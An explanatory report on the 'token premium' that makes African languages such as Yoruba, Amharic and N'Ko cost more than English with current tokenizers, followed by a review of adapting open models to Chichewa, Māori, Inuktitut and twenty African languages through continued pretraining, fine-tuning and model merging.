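Amharic speakers would pay more than English speakers even if a model reasoned equally long in both languages, because most tokenizers split Amharic into more tokens. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 languages and showed how such differences affect the bills of customers who pay by the token.

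Both studies are older than the tokenizers now in use, and neither focuses on Africa. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) repeated the measurement for 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers, including GPT-5's. Somide, who works for two technology firms, DataLens Africa Research and CipherSense AI Technologies, released the measuring tool and results for anyone to use.

### How a tokenizer comes to favour English

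Most current tokenizers are built with a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the two that most often occur side by side in a large sample of text. It adds this pair to the vocabulary as a new token and searches again, treating the pair as a single unit, until the vocabulary is full. GPT-5's tokenizer has about 200,000 entries. If the sample is mostly English, common fragments such as "th" and "ing" are added early, followed by whole words such as "hospital". Yoruba words appear far less often in such a sample, so most of them stay split into several tokens.

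The script also affects how many tokens a word takes. An English letter takes one byte, an Amharic character takes three, and the Yoruba letter ẹ with a tone mark takes five. Byte-pair encoding can join a character's bytes into one token, but only if the tokenizer's training sample contains enough of the language. If it contains almost none, the tokenizer splits words into pieces not much longer than a single byte.

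The extra tokens cost the customer more and take more compute. They also delay the answer, because the model writes one token at a time, and they fill up the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Somide calculates that with GPT-5's tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 57,000 of Yoruba or 14,000 of Amharic.

### What Somide found

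Somide used professional translations of the same sentences, so differences in subject matter wouldn't affect the comparison. For each language and tokenizer, Somide divided the number of tokens by the number of words, then divided the result by the English figure. GPT-5's tokenizer produces 1.22 tokens per word in English and 2.26 in Yoruba, so Yoruba's premium is 1.85. The table shows the premiums for some of the languages.

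| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen 3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.15 | 2.34 | 1.36 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.87 | 2.31 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 | 3.05 | 5.16 | 6.37 |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | 8.73 | 8.86 | 5.96 | 8.75 |

The median premium with GPT-5's tokenizer was 1.88 for the 19 languages in the main collection of sentences. All 19 cost more than English with every tokenizer. The twentieth language, Nigerian Pidgin, had a premium of only 1.03 in a separate set of news articles, because it takes most of its vocabulary from English.

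N'Ko is an alphabet for Bambara and related languages of West Africa. Ten of the 11 tokenizers need nearly the same number of tokens for it, 10.7 to 10.9 per word, which suggests they contain hardly any N'Ko tokens. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs only 7.5, although its vocabulary is much smaller than Gemma 4's. A larger vocabulary doesn't help if the text used to build it leaves out the script.

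The number of tokens needed for Amharic text depends heavily on the developer's choices. GPT-5's tokenizer needs three times as many tokens as Gemma 4's for the same Amharic text. Meta cut its Amharic premium from 9.67 with Llama 3.1 to 3.05 with Llama 4 after enlarging the vocabulary and training on ten times as many non-English tokens. Most of the Amharic premium on GPT-5 therefore comes from how OpenAI built the tokenizer, and OpenAI could remove that part in a later one.

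Yoruba has a fairly high tokenization premium even though it uses the Latin alphabet. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba had a higher premium than Bengali, Hindi, Tamil or Arabic on GPT-4o, which has the same tokenizer as GPT-5. Bengali's premium was 1.56 on GPT-4o, compared with about 4.5 on two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. OpenAI has apparently given the large Asian languages much more room in its vocabulary than it has given Yoruba.

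### Words are the wrong unit for a bill

Somide's premium compares tokens per word, but customers pay for whole messages, and a message can have more or fewer words in one language than in another. The ratio that matters for a bill is:

cost ratio = premium per word × (words in the other language ÷ words in English)

Somide's cost formula leaves out the second factor, the number of words each language needs to express the same meaning. The paper describes the workload as the meaning of 1,000 English words but calculates the cost of 1,000 words in every language. It therefore overstates the cost of languages that need fewer words than English and understates the cost of those that need more.

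Figures from another study supply the missing factor for Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, took 1,997 sentences of English news and divided the total number of tokens in the Wolof translation by the total in the original. This gives the cost ratio directly. Serval and Somide tested five of the same tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per word, relative to English (Somide) | Tokens for the same text, relative to English (Serval) | Second figure divided by first |
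|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 1.63 | 1.73 | 1.06 |

The last column hardly varies, as expected if it reflects the number of words, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The Wolof translations probably have about 7% more words than the English. A Wolof speaker using GPT-5 therefore pays about 1.62 times as much as an English speaker, slightly more than Somide reports. By the same comparison, French has about 15% more words, which raises its premium on GPT-5 from 1.18 to 1.36. The two studies used different sentences, so the texts could explain part of each difference.

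Serval has no figures for Yoruba, but a short parallel text allows a rough estimate. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has 30 words in English. The table combines the word counts of four translations with Somide's premiums for GPT-5.

| Language | Words in Article 1 | Premium per word | Estimated cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 36 | 1.85 | 2.2 |
| Swahili | 19 | 1.54 | 1.0 |
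| Zulu | 15 | 2.26 | 1.1 |
| Amharic | 20 | 7.36 | 4.9 |

These estimates are rough. Swahili almost certainly costs more than English in ordinary use, and the figure of 1.0 probably reflects a terse translation of this one article. The translator's style affects the token count even over a longer text. *Inherited Weights* (2026) compares total token counts for 27 articles of the declaration in 31 languages. It found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations with the same tokenizer.

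The direction of the correction is more reliable than its size. A Zulu word often includes prefixes and suffixes that express what English puts in separate words, so it takes more tokens, but a message needs fewer words. Somide notes this problem with word counts and says that counting characters or bytes per token puts the groups of scripts in the same order. Using word counts therefore affects the cost estimates, but the order is not in dispute.

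Somide's main example is a chat service that handles a million exchanges a month, each with 1,000 words from the user and 1,000 from the model. At GPT-5's prices in June 2026, Somide estimates the annual cost at $183,000 in English, $339,000 in Yoruba, $412,000 in Zulu and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Zulu figure is probably much too high and the Yoruba figure somewhat too low. Amharic might cost about $900,000, which is still too expensive for many services.

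Somide also reports near-perfect agreement between the main collection of sentences and a second one, SIB-200. But SIB-200 is built from the same sentences, so the agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of text. In the news articles, the Yoruba premium was 2.05 instead of 1.85.

### A bill in Yoruba and in English

The cost of using Claude in Yoruba is harder to work out because Anthropic keeps its tokenizer private. Somide's methods include counting Claude's tokens with Anthropic's token-counting service, but the published results have no Claude figures. Serval used that service for English, French and Chinese. The tokenizer shared by Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 splits the English news sentences into 84,000 tokens, while GPT-5's splits them into about 52,000. GPT-5 uses 1.22 tokens per English word, so these Claude models use about two.

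This section uses the GPT-5 estimate of 2.2 as a stand-in for Claude's Yoruba premium. Claude's French premium, 1.45, is in the middle of the range for the seven tokenizers that Serval compared, so its Yoruba premium may not be unusual either. The Yoruba premium would be about 1.6 if Claude's tokenizer resembled the best one for Yoruba in Somide's study, and about 3.1 if it resembled the worst.

Suppose a health service answers a million questions a month. Each question, with the instructions and background information the model needs, is equivalent to 500 English words, and each answer to 200. In English, that is 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens per question. The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and assumes that all four models have the same tokenizer and that all the text is in the user's language.

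| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Monthly bill in English | Monthly bill in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $300 | $660 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $6,000 | $13,200 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $12,000 | $26,400 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $24,000 | $52,800 |

With Haiku, the Yoruba service costs an extra $360 a month, or between about $180 and $630 given the uncertainty about the premium. That is less than a tenth of a cent per question. For short questions on a cheap model, the token premium alone is unlikely to determine whether a service can operate.

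The price gap can be much wider for long documents, because Haiku's prices rise fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. An English document of 60,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents to read. The same document in Yoruba would have about 132,000 tokens, all charged at the higher price, and would cost 6.6 cents, or 11 times as much. Serval describes a similar but smaller effect with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose input price doubles above 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's larger models have no such threshold.

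### What it costs to buy better Yoruba

Moving to a larger model raises the bill far more than the token premium does. Unlike Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but it costs 80 times as much per token. Yoruba also takes 2.2 times as many tokens as English, so the Yoruba service on Fable costs 176 times as much as the English service on Haiku.

The developer might not need Fable if the aim is to answer Yoruba speakers as well as Haiku answers English speakers. A larger model has an advantage here because it is also better in English. Suppose Haiku gets 88% of questions right in English, Sonnet 92% and Opus 93%. Sonnet's Yoruba score would then be about 86%, slightly below Haiku's English score, and Opus's would be just under 90%. On these invented English scores, the service would need Opus, at 88 times the cost of Haiku in English. Sonnet would come close at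 44 times the cost.

If the service's questions are difficult enough to need Fable in English, Yoruba costs only 2.2 times as much. The steep increase applies to simple tasks, which the cheapest model can do well enough in English but not in Yoruba. Many services that a government or charity might want, such as reminders about vaccinations or crop prices, are of this kind.

These bills also exclude reasoning tokens, although Anthropic measured the scores with the models set to their highest effort. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the monthly bill would rise by $1,000 with Haiku and $80,000 with Fable. Reasoning in English would add the same amount to both languages' bills, so on Haiku the Yoruba service would cost $1,660 and the English service $1,300. The ratio would fall to about 1.3, but the Yoruba service would still cost $360 more. If the model reasoned in Yoruba,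 the premium would apply to the reasoning as well.

In this example, a Yoruba speaker loses more because cheap models are weak in Yoruba than because Yoruba text takes more tokens. A small model with better Yoruba would save this service far more money than a perfect tokenizer.

### Whether falling prices solve the problem

Prices per token have fallen quickly. *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, lists Haiku 4.5 in September at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times the current prices of Haiku 5.5. With the same number of tokens, the extra cost of the Yoruba service would have fallen from $3,600 a month to $360.

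However, the same text probably takes more tokens than it used to. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude 4.7 and later models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones. If this applies to Haiku 5.5, the price of processing a given text has still fallen by a factor of about eight. Because token counts can differ between models, comparing the cost of a typical message is more useful to customers than comparing the price per token.

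Splitting text into smaller tokens also makes the premium a misleading measure of progress. Serval found that Claude's French premium fell from about 1.57 with Haiku 4.5 to 1.45 with the newer tokenizer. If the 30% increase in tokens holds for the English text in that comparison, French now takes about 20% more tokens than before, and the premium fell because the English count rose even more.

A price cut lowers the bill by the same proportion in every language, so the ratio between Yoruba and English stays the same. Falling prices greatly help a clinic deciding whether it can afford a service, because that depends on the total bill. But a company choosing which languages to support will compare the cost per customer, and Yoruba will still look more than twice as expensive as English.

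African customers also pay more when their currencies fall against the dollar, because AI companies set their prices in dollars. Somide gives exchange rates of 900 naira to the dollar in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. At an unchanged dollar price, a Nigerian company would therefore have paid 51% more in naira for both its English and Yoruba services.

### Whether developers can switch to a better tokenizer

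A developer can't use Gemma 4's tokenizer with GPT-5, because each model learns to work with one set of tokens. Switching tokenizers therefore usually means switching models. In Somide's Amharic chat example, switching from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 cuts the annual bill from $1.35 million to $49,500. The same text takes about a third as many tokens with Gemma 4, and each token costs about a ninth as much at the prices Somide uses.

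Somide argues that developers can make such changes without worrying about quality, because the premium had almost no correlation (0.04) with GPT-4o's average scores on three tests in 15 African languages. GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, which has a very high premium, but only 37% in Wolof, which has a low one. This suggests that a shortage of training text matters more than the tokenizer. But all the scores come from one model, so a developer would have to test both Gemma 4 and GPT-5 to find out whether Gemma 4 answers as well in Amharic.

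Serval cites a 2026 study of 16 African languages by Lundin and colleagues, in which accuracy was lower for languages with more tokens per word. Somide's sample is small and has only one language with a very high premium, so it can't rule out such an effect.

Yoruba users have less to gain from switching, because Gemma 4's tokenizer is slightly worse for Yoruba than GPT-5's. BLOOM's tokenizer, the best in the study, handles Yoruba much better than GPT-5's, but nobody would now choose such an old model for its answers.

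Companies could make their next models use fewer tokens for African languages, and Serval's experiments with French suggest that this might not require much added text. Serval built tokenizers with 50,000 entries from English and French text in different proportions. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Increasing the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%.

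The result is encouraging, but a commercial tokenizer has to make room for many languages as well as computer code, so Yoruba could never have a quarter of the sample. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), which trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, also found differences between languages that don't come from competition with English. Enlarging every vocabulary didn't remove them. Choosing a suitable size for each language reduced them substantially, but that isn't possible with a single shared vocabulary.

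Adding tokens to an existing model's tokenizer could also lower the premium. Somide estimates that 10,000 to 50,000 new tokens for African languages could bring the N'Ko premium down to between two and three, but didn't test this. When Serval used a simple method to add 24,269 French tokens to Qwen 3's tokenizer, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. The model would also need further training to learn what the new tokens mean. N'Ko's premium is much higher than French's, so the same effort might reduce it more.

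### Translating into English first

A developer can also have a cheap model translate the question into English, pass it to an expensive model, and have the cheap one translate the answer back. The cheap model has to read and write Yoruba, so the developer still pays the premium, but at the cheap model's lower price. In the health service, translating in both directions with Haiku would cost about $1,200 a month.

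| Main model | Directly in Yoruba | Through English |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $660 | $1,500 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $13,200 | $7,200 |
| Fable 5.2 | $52,800 | $25,200 |

Translating with Haiku more than doubles the bill if Haiku also answers the questions, but roughly halves it if Fable answers them. The saving risks some loss of quality because Fable, the better model, receives only Haiku's translation. If Haiku mistranslates a symptom, Fable will give a fluent answer to the wrong question, and the clinic and the patient may not notice.

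The risk is greatest for languages that have little text as well as a token premium. *M-GATE* found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of models' translations and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, though newer models are catching up in low-resource languages. Somide recommends working directly in the user's language if the model is good enough, because translation adds delay and can change the meaning. For a language with almost no text, such as Inuktitut, translation may be the only practical way to use a capable model.

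### Who can lower the premium

Users can do little about the premium. They can write in English, if they know it, or leave out Yoruba tone marks, as many people do when typing. Leaving them out probably saves tokens but makes some words ambiguous. Chatbot subscribers don't pay per token, but they will reach any token limit sooner.

The developer of a service has more choice. In the health example, most of the input could be instructions and medical background, which the developer can write in English even if the patient's question and the answer are in Yoruba. If the question accounts for 50 of the 500 words, the bill with Haiku falls from $660 to about $550. The saving is limited because most of the cost comes from the answer, which is still in Yoruba. Anthropic also charges a tenth of the usual input price on Haiku for text that the model has recently processed and stored, which reduces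 the cost of sending the same instructions repeatedly.

Only the company that trains the model can remove the cause, and it has a limited incentive to do so. Giving Yoruba more places in the vocabulary leaves fewer for English and computer code, which most of its customers use. Serval reports that Petrov and colleagues considered charging by the character and found that it still leaves a disparity between languages. A company could instead charge the same for equivalent messages in every language, but other customers would then have to pay for the extra compute.

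A company could at least publish the number of tokens its models need in each language, as Somide asks. A developer in Lagos could then estimate a bill before building anything. Outsiders can already measure some of this with Anthropic's free token-counting service. Serval used it on 7,991 sentences, and anyone with a set of parallel sentences could do the same for Yoruba.

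## Adapting an existing model to Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut

A developer who needs a cheap model that is better at Chichewa or Yoruba can train an existing model further on text in that language, a method called continued pretraining. Training a good model from scratch would take far more text than these languages have.

In January 2026, Zamir and colleagues published BYOL (Bring Your Own Language), a complete recipe for adapting an existing model to a new language. They tried it on Chichewa and Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, has too little text for continued pretraining, so they built a translation system for it instead.

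An earlier project, *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), trained a separate small model for each of 350 languages, using at most 125 million parameters and a gigabyte of text per model. In 98 of 204 languages, these models predicted text better than three multilingual models more than ten times their size. But they did much worse on tests of reasoning. A gigabyte of text can apparently teach a model a lot about a language's structure, but not much arithmetic or science. Continued pretraining avoids this problem by starting with a model that has already learned arithmetic and science from other languages.

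### How Microsoft adapted a model to Chichewa

The first step is to count how much text the language has, to decide between continued pretraining and translation. The next is to choose a model and a translation system. Zamir and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 1,250 English sentences on 25 subjects. Each candidate translated them into Chichewa and back, and the researchers compared the results with the originals. Google's Gemma 3 scored 11.0 BLEU, well ahead of two other open models. Among translation systems, Microsoft's own Azure Translator scored highest at 44.9, ahead of Google Translate at 42.4. This test is cheap because it needs no Chichewa speakers, but a system that leaves a difficult word in English gets full marks for that word.

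The Chichewa text came from *FineWeb2*. GPT-5 rewrote every document as a rough draft, correcting the formatting, expanding the content and removing toxic material. The researchers also used Azure Translator to translate English educational web pages into Chichewa. The final mixture had equal parts of rewritten Chichewa, translated Chichewa and English, which they included to keep the model from losing its English ability. The mixture totalled 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori, and the models trained on it four times.

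To find out which ingredients mattered, the researchers trained the version with 4 billion parameters on four different mixtures:

| Training text | Average score in Chichewa |
|---|---|
| None (original Gemma 3) | 40.0 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.8 |
| Chichewa web text rewritten by GPT-5 | 49.4 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.6 |
| Rewritten Chichewa, English, and English translated into Chichewa | 51.8 |

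Ordinary web text accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, and GPT-5's rewriting added only 0.7 points. The translated text added 2.2 points, but that may overstate its value, because Azure Translator produced both that text and the Chichewa versions of most of the tests. A model trained on its output has an advantage on those tests, even where the translations are wrong.

Synthetic data is risky because a model learns its mistakes along with the language. After GPT-5's rewriting, little or no Chichewa in the mixture was exactly as a speaker had written it. If GPT-5 and Azure Translator both misuse a word, the model has little chance to learn the correct use.

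After continued pretraining, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Zamir and colleagues therefore fine-tuned theirs on about 720,000 requests paired with good answers, nearly half of them in English and most of the rest machine-translated. Chichewa speakers wrote only 688 of these pairs, about one in a thousand.

### Merging the new model with the old one

The fine-tuned model was much better in Chichewa than Gemma but worse in many other languages. The researchers repaired most of this damage by merging it with Google's own chat version of Gemma:

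M = G_PT + α(G_IT − G_PT) + β(E − G_PT)

M is the merged model, G_PT is Gemma before any training to follow instructions, G_IT is Google's chat version, and E is the Chichewa model. Each of these stands for a full set of parameters. The first bracket is the change Google's chat training made to each parameter, and the second is the change from the Chichewa training. The merged model is G_PT plus a fraction α of the first change and a fraction β of the second. This works because the chat and Chichewa models both started from G_PT, so a given parameter still has a similar function in each.

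Zamir and colleagues tried fractions that add up to one and chose α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. G_PT then cancels out, and merging, which takes no further training, produces a weighted average of Google's chat model (40%) and the Chichewa model (60%). A parameter of 1.2 in the first and 0.7 in the second becomes 0.9.

Merging also restored most of Gemma's safety training. On ToxiGen, an English test about toxic language, the original 4-billion-parameter chat model scored 81.5, the Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. A good score in English doesn't guarantee safe answers in Chichewa, and the researchers say merging alone is unlikely to make those answers safe.

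### What the adapted models can do

Zamir and colleagues report an average improvement of about 12% over strong multilingual models on 12 tests. The figure seems to be in percentage points, since the adapted models score 9 to 14 points higher than Gemma chat models of the same size. The 4-billion-parameter adapted models also outscore the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, by 1.0 point in Chichewa and 2.9 in Māori. The table gives some of the Chichewa results.

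| Test | Translated by | Gemma 4B | Adapted 4B | Gemma 27B | Adapted 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | People | 45.4 | 53.6 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| Reading comprehension | People | 29.0 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 62.4 |
| Translation into Chichewa (chrF++) | People | 25.4 | 48.9 | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| Hard science questions | Azure | 33.3 | 50.4 | 66.1 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics | Azure | 11.2 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
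| Cause and effect | Azure | 52.2 | 66.4 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Average of all 12 | | 36.9 | 50.9 | 49.9 | 55.5 |

The gains on the human-translated tests show that adaptation did more than teach the models Azure's style. The small adapted model writes better Chichewa than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but still trails it by 9 to 16 points in general knowledge, science and mathematics.

The large model's low average comes mainly from seven tests, including reading comprehension and cause and effect. On these tests, the scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers rather than having it write one. The large model scored 54.8% on cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. That is oddly low for a model that answers 62.6% of four-option knowledge questions correctly, so this scoring method may underestimate its comprehension.

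The researchers also had the models answer 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and used GPT-5 to pick the better answer in each pair. The small Chichewa model lost narrowly to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, winning 47% of the comparisons. The adapted 12-billion-parameter model won 66.5% against the same Gemma and 49.1% against GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. But GPT-5 had also rewritten the training text, and it may favour wording like its own.

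Adaptation doesn't change the tokenizer, so the translated fine-tuning examples take about 34% more tokens in Chichewa than in English, and 51% more in Māori. Still, a good model with 4 billion parameters is cheap to run and could run on a laptop without an internet connection.

### Reaching Inuktitut through translation

Inuktitut has little text on the web but an unusual amount of translated text. The legislature of Nunavut, the Canadian territory where most speakers live, publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, which gave the researchers 1.3 million sentence pairs. The territory's government supplied news articles and children's books, and GPT-5 extracted about 30,000 more pairs from them.

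Zamir and colleagues trained one translation model for each direction and produced additional training examples by back-translation. For the model that writes Inuktitut, they took 70,000 Inuktitut sentences from the web and had an early version of the Inuktitut-to-English model translate them. The resulting English may be clumsy, but the model learns to produce the Inuktitut, which people wrote. This makes back-translation safer than training a model to write a language from machine-made text.

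| System | BLEU into English | BLEU into Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, given five examples | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Azure Translator | 29.2 | 11.9 |
| BYOL | 32.8 | 16.3 |

The average gain over Azure Translator is about 4 BLEU. Some of it may come from testing on sentences from the same debates, articles and books as the training pairs. On news articles translated into English, the gain was only 0.5. Both new models still did far better than GPT-5, though each has only about 70 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions. A small model can beat a much larger general one at this task when it has more than a million translated sentences to learn from.

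A chatbot user would need both models, one to translate the question and one to translate the answer. Zamir and colleagues tested only the translation of questions, using a multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were more than 50% less accurate when the questions were in Inuktitut than when they were in English. Translating the questions into English first recovered 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5, so most of the loss remained. Translation into Inuktitut, which a chatbot's answers would need, is much weaker.

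### Adapting one model to twenty African languages

*AfriqueLLM* applied continued pretraining to 20 African languages at once, using 26 billion tokens of text. For Llama 3.1, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the average score for translation from English into African languages doubled from 18.4 to 36.7. The scores use chrF++, which credits matching strings of letters.

| Language | In the training text | Before | After |
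|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa | Yes | 12.5 | 45.6 |
| Zulu | Yes | 12.4 | 49.7 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 12.7 | 27.4 |
| Luganda | No | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| Wolof | No | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Ewe | No | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Average of 24 languages | | 18.4 | 36.7 |

Luganda probably improved because it is a Bantu language, like Chichewa, Zulu and several others in the training text. Ewe and Wolof, which have no close relatives in that text, barely changed.

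Later the researchers expanded the training text to 50 African languages, including Ewe and Wolof, for a newer model with 4 billion parameters. The Ewe score rose from 6.9 to 31.0 and the Wolof score from 6.9 to 25.8, although each language had only about 18 million tokens of text, repeated five times. The average over several kinds of test in the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3. The earlier Ewe and Wolof scores were therefore low because the training text lacked those languages, and a fairly small model could learn both.

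Training on African web text alone didn't improve every skill. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma's score on African-language mathematics problems fell slightly, from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding computer code, mathematics and a small amount of text translated by GPT-4.1 raised the score to 30.9. Adaptation also lowered Llama's average in English from 68.1 to 60.6, and the project did not use merging to repair this.

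Some of the reported gains are hard to trust because the starting scores depend on how researchers prompt the unadapted model. On the same Chichewa-to-English translation test, *AfriqueLLM* reports a score of 9.1 for the unadapted Gemma 12B, while Zamir and colleagues report 48.9. Gemma was probably failing to produce a clean translation in the *AfriqueLLM* set-up. The gains for Llama are more reliable because the two projects report similar Chichewa scores for the unadapted model.

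### When adapted models make worse tutors

Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, tested models as tutors for English speakers who are learning one of ten African languages. GPT-5.2 graded the answers on their accuracy and on how well they taught. The AfriqueLLM models did far worse than the ordinary chat models from the same families:

| Model family | Ordinary chat model | AfriqueLLM model |
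|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama 8B | 58.5 | 33.4 |

Even a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 50.7. Belay and colleagues suggest that the AfriqueLLM models had the wrong kind of training text for teaching in English. A simpler explanation is that these models were never trained to follow instructions. Belay and colleagues describe all the models they tested as instruction-tuned, but the AfriqueLLM project says that its models are not. A model that can only continue a text will be a poor tutor even if its Yoruba is good. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about continued pretraining itself, but it shows why BYOL's later steps, fine-tuning and merging, are necessary.

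Belay and colleagues then made tutors of their own. They collected about 195,000 dictionary entries, which native speakers checked, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turn them into lessons. After fine-tuning on these and on pairs of good and bad answers, Llama's score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 and Gemma's from 59.9 to 65.9. The test questions came from the same process as the lessons, which probably raised the scores.

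### Learning a language from one grammar book

Belay and colleagues chose dictionaries because about 75% of languages have one, whereas 95% lack enough text to train a language model. About 60% of languages have a grammar book, and if a model could learn a language from one, the shortage of text would matter much less.

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua and almost no presence on the web. The models received passages from a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in the prompt, with no further training. The best model scored 45.8 on chrF, a measure similar to chrF++, when translating into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google gave the whole book to Gemini 1.5 Pro and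 reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) disputed what the models had learned. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, they separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit for translation came from the examples. A small conventional translation model trained on the same examples did about as well. The explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

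This suggests that a community with little money would do better to pay people to translate sentences than to put a grammar book in a chatbot's prompt. The translated sentences can also be used to train a cheap translation model, while the book can add hundreds of thousands of tokens to every question.

### How much compute adaptation takes

The published token counts give a rough estimate of the compute, at six operations per parameter per token. The BYOL figures below include continued pretraining and fine-tuning. The hours assume the speed the AfriqueLLM project measured on Nvidia's H100 chips, about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. For comparison, the last row gives Google's original training of Gemma, which used 12 trillion tokens according to the company's technical report.

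| Training | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL, Chichewa, 4 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 50 |
| BYOL, Chichewa, 12 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 155 |
| BYOL, Māori, 12 billion parameters | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 235 |
| AfriqueLLM, 20 languages, Llama 8B | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,160 |
| Google's Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 8.6 × 10²³ | 710,000 |

Adapting the larger Gemma to Chichewa took about 1/4,600 of the compute Google had used to train it. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the final training run would cost less than $500.

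Preparing the text would cost an outsider much more. Rewriting about 144 million tokens of Chichewa would cost at least $1,400 at GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, not counting reasoning tokens. Machine-translating about 1.2 billion characters would cost $12,000 at an assumed $10 per million characters. Failed experiments and the salaries of six researchers probably cost more than all of this together.

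These low costs depend on scaling that others have paid for. Google trained the model that BYOL starts from, and OpenAI's large models rewrote the text and matched the Inuktitut sentences. A Gemini model generated the lessons for the language tutors. Adaptation is therefore a strong reason to spend a little more on large models once they exist, though it gives little reason not to train them.

The quality of the original model also matters. The best AfriqueLLM model was adapted from Qwen 3 14B, which was weak in African languages but strong in English. Adaptation raised its average score from 40.3 to 63.6, above the unadapted Gemma 27B's 60.7. The researchers conclude that general ability is a better starting point than prior exposure to the languages.

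Adaptation also adds less when the original model is better. Qwen 3 4B averaged 31.5 in the 20 African languages, and continued pretraining raised this by 23.4 points. The newer Qwen 3.5 4B started at 46.0 and gained only 11.1. After adaptation, the newer model still scored higher, at 57.1 compared with 54.9. Keeping the training text, and not only the adapted model, lets a developer repeat the process cheaply whenever a better model comes out instead of soon falling behind.

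### Who paid, and who can use the results

Microsoft paid BYOL's researchers and supplied the Azure services they used. Anyone can download the adapted models, the code and a general-knowledge test professionally translated into all three languages. The models are still covered by Google's terms of use for Gemma 3, so a ministry of health in Malawi could run one on its own computers but would have to follow those terms.

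The Government of Nunavut helped translate the test into Inuktitut and supplied the articles and books. Its largest contribution was probably indirect. Nunavut's public institutions had for years paid people to translate the legislature's debates so that residents could follow them in either language, and those translations became the main training data.

The AfriqueLLM project relied on Canadian research funding, a grant programme at the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and computing credits from Microsoft. None of its listed funders is an African government or company. The project released its models for anyone to download.

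In Malawi, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation are paying for more Chichewa text. Whitehead's *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* (2026) reported the launch in June 2026, but work had begun earlier. *Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access in Malawi* (2025), a workshop listing from the Malawian university MUBAS, describes a project with local publishers, media houses and the National Statistical Office to build a digital library of Chichewa for training AI models. According to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models*, the project is called the Malawi Low Resource Language Data Trust Initiative and is assembling licensed text.

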